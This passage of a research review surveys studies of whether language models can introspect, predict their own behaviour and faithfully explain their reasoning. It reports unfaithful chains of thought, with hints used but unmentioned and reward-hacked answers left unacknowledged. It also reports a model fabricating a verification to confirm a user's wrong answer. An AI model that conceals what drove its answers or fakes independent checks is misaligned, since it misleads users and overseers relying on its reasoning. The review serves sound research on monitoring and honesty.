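No developer trains a model on injected concepts, so the circuit must have formed for some other reason. Gemma's base model, before post-training, claimed to detect a thought in about 40 per cent of trials, whether or not a concept had been injected. Lindsey had also found that none of the base models tested could tell trials with an injection from trials without one.

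The stages of OLMo 3.1 32B show when this changes. After pretraining, its developers fine-tuned it on example replies, which left it with many false alarms. They next used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to raise the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. False alarms then fell almost to zero while some true detections remained. Macar and colleagues repeated this step with variations, starting from the fine-tuned model:

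| Further training | Discrimination, in points |
|---|---|
| DPO on preference pairs | +14.4 |
| DPO with the preferences shuffled | +0.6 |
| DPO with the preferences reversed | −21.8 |
| Fine-tuning on the preferred replies alone | −13.5 |

A negative figure means the model claimed to detect a thought more often when there was none. The comparison between better and worse replies evidently matters, since training on the better replies alone did not work. The subject of the replies mattered much less, since every kind of data in the set produced some discrimination by itself. No one has yet explained why learning to prefer one reply to another has this effect.

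This seems to conflict with Rubin and colleagues' finding that a base model can locate an injection. The two results are compatible if pretraining teaches a model to use traces of a disturbance, and post-training teaches it to answer "no" unless there is evidence for "yes". Gemma's gates fit this explanation, because their characteristic response to injections was much weaker in the base model.

Post-training also seems to make models report less than they detect. Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that leads it to refuse requests. At a lower injection strength, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3 per cent. The researchers suspect that post-training teaches models to deny having thoughts, and that this also suppresses accurate reports. Lederman and Mahowald found signs of the same suppression in trials where their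 models denied detecting anything. In the middle layers, the probability of "yes" relative to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times its value in control trials, but it fell again in the late layers.

### Training models to detect injections

If models under-report, a small amount of training might help. Macar and colleagues used 400 concepts to train a single vector that is added to Gemma's activations on every trial. On 100 other concepts, it raised the detection rate by 75 percentage points and the rate of both detecting and correctly naming the concept by 55, with no false alarms. They argue that one constant vector has little capacity to create a new detector and probably makes the model more likely to report what it already detects internally. However, the mechanism did change somewhat under this training, as the main gate became less important and features in later layers took over some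 of its role.

Joshua Fonseca Rivera and David Demitri Africa (2026) got better results with more extensive training. They fine-tuned models to detect injections and reached 95.5 per cent detection and 71.2 per cent correct naming on new concepts, again without false alarms. The training also made the models less reliable at refusing requests. Hahami and colleagues later used a method they call introspection fine-tuning to improve small models' ability to locate an altered sentence.

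Information in the prompt can also have a large effect on detection. Theia Pearson-Vogel and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model only during the first turn of a conversation, so the model had to rely on stored keys and values when they asked about the concept later. Detection rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent when the prompt included an accurate explanation of how a model might introspect.

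These results make it harder to claim that models can't report changes to their activations. They are weaker evidence of what models do without fine-tuning, and Singh and colleagues exclude fine-tuned models from their tests because training may install a detector made for the task. Rubin and colleagues describe work by Zilu Tang and colleagues in which trained models reported a signal accurately by using information that only correlated with it. Training on direct interventions reduced this reliance, because an intervention can change the signal without changing what normally accompanies it.

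Detection also matters for safety research, where researchers often steer a model by adding vectors to change or test its behaviour. They can't assume that the model fails to detect the steering. Zou and colleagues point out, in discussing Rivera and Africa's work, that compliance doesn't show a failure to detect it either, because the models in that work could detect steering without resisting it.

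### Untested models and natural states

None of these studies ran the detection test on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Lindsey finished testing before Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out. Gurnee and colleagues made injections into Sonnet 4.5 along J-space directions, but tested only whether it could name a concept. The other studies used open-weights models from 2024 and 2025. Injection requires access to a model's activations, so only the developer of a closed model, or people the developer gives access to, can run the test on it.

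Lindsey suggests that introspective awareness may improve as models become more capable, since Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. But the trend depends on these two closely related models, and among the other seven, the more capable models did not clearly do better. Reasoning could also affect detection. Lederman and Mahowald switched off Qwen's thinking mode, so their results don't show whether reasoning first would lead a model to detect more injections or just report more false alarms.

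Defenders can still claim that some models detect a change in their activations and report it through an internal route, with few or no false alarms under the right prompt. They can add, from the prefill experiment, that a model can consult an earlier state to judge whether it meant to say something. But researchers planted every state in these experiments, and most were far larger or stranger than those that arise in normal use. A model that notices a planted thought about bread may be unable to notice that it is guessing, or that a hint in the prompt has changed its answer.

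## Whether models can predict and explain their own behaviour

Researchers can test what a model knows about itself without adding anything to its activations, by asking what it would do in some situation, putting it in that situation and comparing its prediction with its behaviour. Explanations are harder to check, because a model can correctly predict its answer without identifying what causes it.

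### Predicting one's own answers

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could predict their own behaviour without producing it first. For example, a model asked to continue the words "Near the summits of Mount" might write "Fuji". The researchers put the same words inside a hypothetical question that asked the model for the second character of what it would write. The correct answer was "u" for a model that would write "Fuji" and "v" for one that would write "Everest". The model had to answer without a chain of thought.

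Before fine-tuning, models predicted their own behaviour about as well as if they had always guessed their most common reply. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on six sets of tasks left out of the training. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent.

A model could improve in this way just by learning patterns from the examples. To rule this out, the researchers trained a second model on the same record of the first one's behaviour:

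| Model making the prediction | Predicting Llama 3.1 70B | Predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

GPT-4o and Llama each predicted their own behaviour better than the other model did. A difference in general ability can't explain an advantage that holds in both directions. A shortage of examples can't explain it either, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent after 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 percentage points.

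Binder and colleagues next changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. This training included no hypothetical questions. Where GPT-4o's answers had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent. Its predictions therefore did not come only from a fixed description of itself learned from the earlier examples.

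The predictions also reflected how likely each answer was. If a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60 per cent of the time, "bear" 30 per cent and "bat" 10 per cent, it should predict "a" as the second letter with a probability of 70 per cent. Although the training examples had shown only the most likely answer, Llama's average error in these probabilities on a task about lists of animals fell from 23.0 to 8.7 after training on its own behaviour, compared with 21.3 after training on GPT-4o's.

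Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate their own answers. The middle layers would work out "Fuji", and later layers would extract the "u", much as Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified a spider before giving its number of legs. Since a single forward pass can't produce a whole review, this would explain why the models failed to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of a response.

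Llama was also no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would change its answer when asked, "Are you sure?" Llama's accuracy was 74.5 per cent, and GPT-4o's was 76.5 per cent.

Singh and colleagues accept that simulation gives a model privileged access, because an outsider can't recover the simulated answer from the prompt. But they don't consider it second-order, because the model only needs to represent "Fuji", not itself thinking about Fuji. As Binder and colleagues acknowledge, simulation also has little practical use for such short answers, because anyone who can run the model can give it the original prompt and read the response.

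### No advantage in judgements about language

Song, Hu and Mahowald looked for a similar advantage in models without special training. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, they used the fact that a model's probabilities already contain a preference between any two sentences:

direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

They then asked the model which of the two was better English, and calculated its stated preference from the probabilities it gave to the answers "1" and "2". If a model uses its own probabilities to answer, its stated preferences should match its own direct preferences more closely than they match another model's.

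However, a model is always most similar to itself, so the researchers looked for an advantage beyond what similarity would predict. They tested 21 open-weights models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, including some that differed from each other only in the random numbers used to start their training.

The models judged grammar well whether measured by their stated preferences or by the probabilities they assigned, but the two measures agreed only weakly, with correlations no higher than 0.25. A model's stated preferences matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a nearly identical model. A second experiment, on choosing the next word, gave the same result. It included nonsense sentences and random strings of words, which have no correct next word that could have led all the models to agree.

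The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Binder and colleagues also found little self-prediction before fine-tuning, so the training may teach a model to simulate its answer when asked. But they did not control for similarity between models, and GPT-4o had to learn from examples the behaviour that Llama already had. A stronger test would train nearly identical models to predict each other and check whether each still had an advantage in predicting itself.

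### Predicting labels made from activations

Instead of asking about behaviour, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, asked models to report on their activations. The method imitates neurofeedback, in which people see a live score calculated from their brain activity and try to change it. The researchers ran short sentences about moral and immoral acts through a model, averaged each sentence's activations into a vector h, and compared it with a chosen direction w:

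label = 1 if w·h is above a cut-off, and 0 otherwise

The model then received a series of labelled sentences and had to label a new one without being told what the labels meant. Its accuracy rose with the number of examples. It was most accurate when w was the direction that separated moral from immoral sentences. It was also fairly accurate with some principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, and more accurate with those that accounted for more of the variation. Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can monitor a small part of their activations.

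Singh and colleagues trained first-layer classifiers that undermine the results for principal components. These classifiers matched the model even though they received only an average of each sentence's token vectors, which discards word order.

Singh and colleagues tested the moral labels differently, because a model could learn them by judging the acts described, without inspecting its activations. For example, one sentence in the data describes telling a baby "I loved her when she cried", and its counterpart replaces "loved" with "hated". They therefore shuffled the moral labels before using them to choose w. The resulting direction was arbitrary, but it still gave every sentence a definite label that a model with access to its activations could in principle have learned. Accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common label.

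Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues applied the method to conflicting beliefs in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026). A prompt might contain evidence that the capital of France is Rome, and the model had to report how strongly its activations favoured Paris or Rome. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers on only the first-layer vectors for "France" and "Rome". On Gemma 3 27B, the classifiers reached 57 and 50 per cent accuracy on the two sets of labels, compared with 48 and 42 per cent for the model's reports. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers use simple properties, such as how common a name is.

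Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also altered the activations and found that the model's reports changed, which shows that the activations affect the reports. But if the model computes its answer from the names, altering its representation of a name would change the answer in the same way.

Ji-An and colleagues claimed that models can control their activations too. When told to imitate one of the labels, a model wrote new sentences whose activations moved in the right direction. But a sentence about helping someone tends to produce "moral" activations whatever the reason for writing it. In *In-Context Neurofeedback*, Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) prevented models from using their choice of sentence to change their activations, by telling four models to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, the model received a score from 0 to 100 and had to try to raise it without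 being told what the score measured.

The score came from a probe for a property such as positive sentiment. It was higher for positive activations in one condition, higher for negative activations in another, and random in a third. On neutral sentences, activations in the middle layer became more positive in all three conditions, so the feedback can't have been the main cause. Some differences between the conditions were statistically significant, but they were small and varied across models and datasets. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) reports small but significant effects in three of ten models when the sentence was fixed.

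These results are compatible with Lindsey's finding that models could think about aquariums while copying a sentence, because Lindsey's prompt named the concept. In Aoki and colleagues' test, a model would have to discover which aspect of its activations affected the score.

### Describing a behaviour learned from examples

Fine-tuning can give a model a habit that the training examples never describe. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models then made statements such as "The code I write is insecure". Song, Hu and Mahowald suggest that the models' pretraining text may already have linked such code with descriptions of it, in which case the models could have made these statements without examining their own behaviour.

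Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Self-Interpretability* by training arbitrary preferences into GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The models made choices for 100 imaginary people, such as which flat or refrigerator to buy. Each option had five numerical attributes, and each person had a random weight between −100 and 100 for every attribute. If x(i) is the value of attribute i and p(i) its weight, an option's score is

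score = Σ p(i) × (x(i) − min(i)) / (max(i) − min(i))

Leaving other attributes aside, suppose someone buying a washing machine gives noise a weight of −100 and price a weight of −50. One machine is a quarter of the way up the noise range and three quarters of the way up the price range, so it scores −25 − 37.5 = −62.5. Another is three quarters of the way up the noise range and a quarter of the way up the price range, so it scores −75 − 12.5 = −87.5. The buyer prefers the first machine because quietness matters more to them than price.

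The models were trained on 5,000 example choices but never shown the attribute weights behind them. Singh and colleagues report that the weights inferred from the models' later choices correlated .84 and .87 with the intended ones, so the models had learned the preferences. When asked in separate conversations how heavily they had weighted each attribute, the models gave answers that correlated .54 and .50 with the weights that drove their choices. Models without the training could not guess the weights, and the trained models could not see their earlier choices when they answered.

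This is better evidence than most, although an outsider could also calculate the weights by sampling enough of the model's choices. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning on choices might also have created a stored description of the preferences, which the model later retrieved like any other fact. The report would then be accurate but would not come from monitoring a decision.

### Looking for a shared cause

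If a model's choices and its reports rely on the same internal preferences, damaging or removing those preferences should affect both. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for this shared cause by repeating the experiment with open-weights models. They trained adapters (small sets of weights added to a model's layers) on the choices alone.

Qwen3-32B learned to choose well before it could report its preferences:

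| Training steps | Choices and intended weights | Choices and reported weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The figures are correlations. Smaller Qwen models also learned to make the right choices, but did not learn to report the new preferences accurately. The reports from the models with four and eight billion parameters correlated negatively with their choices, which the researchers can't explain.

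Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapters from successive layers of the 32-billion-parameter model to find where it stored the preferences. The version that reported accurately depended on adapters five or six layers lower than the earlier version did. They suggest that a model can use a preference in a report only if the preference is available before the layers that put information into words. In a further experiment that supports this, Qwen3-14B could not report accurately when they trained all 40 layers, but did much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

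They then built 32 pairs of adapters, each for a new imaginary person. Both adapters in a pair chose well, but only one reported accurately. For each adapter, they estimated how much every part contributed to the choices and to the reports. The average similarity between these two patterns was 0.34 for the models that reported accurately and 0.08 for the others. Contributions to the reports peaked at layer 38 in both groups, while contributions to the choices peaked at layer 38 in the accurate reporters and layer 49 in the others.

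To test this causally, the researchers kept only the adapter parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the adapter's effect. This makes it less likely that their reports came from a separately stored description.

The method can't yet verify an individual model, because some accurate and inaccurate adapters have similar scores. Every accurate adapter was also built on the 3,000-step version and every inaccurate one on the 1,000-step version, so longer training could have increased the measured overlap for reasons unrelated to accurate reporting. Even a shared cause would show only that a model can report a lasting preference, not that it can observe the computation behind a particular choice.

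### How a model says it adds two numbers

Claude 3.5 Haiku can add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced the computation. One set of features estimated that the sum was near 92. Another used the 6 and the 9 to compute the last digit, 5. Together, these gave 95.

When asked how it had got the answer, Claude described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the one, then add the tens. The answer was right and the explanation was plausible, but Claude had used a different method. It had probably learned to explain addition from text written by people, while its own method developed because it helped to predict the right number. People do something similar when they explain their choices using a theory of what would cause them.

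Ji-An and colleagues contrast this with a case from the same research in which the steps Claude wrote matched its internal ones. To calculate floor(5 × √0.64), it has to find that the square root is 0.8, multiply by 5 to get 4, and round down. The difference may arise because the model can easily put 0.8 and 4 into words, whereas "somewhere near 92" is part of a parallel estimate that the usual explanation doesn't include. Two examples from one model can't establish this.

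### Hints that change the answer

Nobody has traced the internal computation behind most answers, but researchers can test a model's explanation by changing something in the prompt that affects the answer and checking whether the explanation mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one test, they arranged the worked examples so that the right answer was always "(A)". In another, they suggested an answer. The models often switched to a wrong answer and wrote a chain of thought to justify it, but almost never mentioned the pattern or the suggestion.

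Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark from a supposed expert or an answer hidden in the prompt's metadata. They then looked at cases in which the hint had changed the model's answer and asked how often its reasoning acknowledged this:

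admission rate = switches to the hinted answer that mention the hint / all switches to the hinted answer

On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. When a hint presented the answer as coming from unauthorised access to a system, which a user would particularly want to know about, Claude mentioned using it 41 per cent of the time and R1 19 per cent. Chains of thought that left out a hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the omissions were not a result of brevity.

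These models date from early 2025, and the rates may be different in newer ones. An omission also doesn't show that a model is hiding something, because the admission rate can't distinguish between possible explanations. A hint might make one answer slightly more likely at every step without the model ever representing the hint's influence. In other cases, the model may have the information but leave it out because its training rewards a conventional solution.

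Binder and colleagues found that models had no advantage over other models in predicting when the question "Are you sure?" would change their own answers. There is therefore little reason to expect them to explain the effect of that social pressure any better afterwards.

### Reasoning that does the work and reasoning that decorates it

Hints are a severe test of whether a chain of thought shows how the model reached its answer, because the model can get the hinted answer without reasoning. It then doesn't need the chain of thought to work out the answer, and the chain of thought can become a justification for an answer already settled. When a model tracks a ball under five cups through a long series of swaps, however, its answer may depend on the positions it writes down.

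One way to tell the two apart is to edit the text. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes and checked whether the answer changed. If it stays the same, the model probably did not need the missing or altered steps. Models relied on their reasoning much more on some tasks than on others. The probe's ability to identify DeepSeek-R1's answer to a general-knowledge question from the first step is further evidence that a long explanation may follow a decision rather than lead to it.

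However, a reasoning step can affect the answer and still be misleading about how the model arrived at it. In another example from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku for floor(5 × cos(23423)) and says he worked it out by hand and got 4. Claude can't easily calculate this cosine, but it writes that the value is about 0.8, multiplies by 5 and confirms the user's answer. The researchers found that it had worked backwards from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8.

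The cosine of 23,423 radians is about 0.76, which gives an answer of 3. If someone corrected the 0.8 in the text, Claude might well change its final answer, so the step could pass the editing test as real reasoning. But the step came from the user's claim, which the chain of thought appeared to check independently. To detect this, researchers would have to change the user's number and see whether the stated cosine also changed.

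The written steps may be enough to find a wrong calculation, but understanding why the model chose those steps also requires knowing what influenced them.

### Training models to explain themselves

Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers does little to make a model's explanations more honest. Chen and colleagues found that it at first made a model more likely to mention hints it had used, but the rate levelled off at 28 per cent on one set of questions and 20 per cent on another. They also trained models in artificial environments that rewarded choosing a marked wrong answer. The models learned to choose it on more than 99 per cent of prompts, but in most of the environments they mentioned the mark less than 2 per cent of the time.

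Plunkett and colleagues knew the weights behind the models' choices, so they were able to train the models on examples of accurate reports. For kinds of choice not included in this training, the correlation between reported and actual weights rose to .74 for GPT-4o and .75 for GPT-4o mini.

The training also improved reports about preferences that nobody had deliberately instilled. For choices that had not appeared in any of the fine-tuning, the correlations rose from .46 to .71 and from .40 to .70. This suggests that the models learned something more general than a list of the artificial weights. They may have become better at introspection, but better general knowledge of how models weigh such attributes could also improve the reports. Comparing the reports with another model's guesses about the same preferences would help to distinguish these explanations.

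Other researchers train models to describe activations directly. Belinda Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to explain their own internal features and which parts of an input caused an output. Atkinson and colleagues report that a model needed far fewer examples to learn to explain itself than to learn to explain another model. Adam Karvonen and colleagues (2025) trained "activation oracles", models that take an activation vector as input and answer questions about it.

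Singh and colleagues doubt that a model demonstrates introspection when it explains its own activations better than a different model can. They attribute the advantage to the architecture, because the model already uses the representations it is explaining, whereas a different model must first learn how they correspond to its own. The explanations could still be useful to someone inspecting a model, provided that researchers check them against measurements or interventions not used in training.
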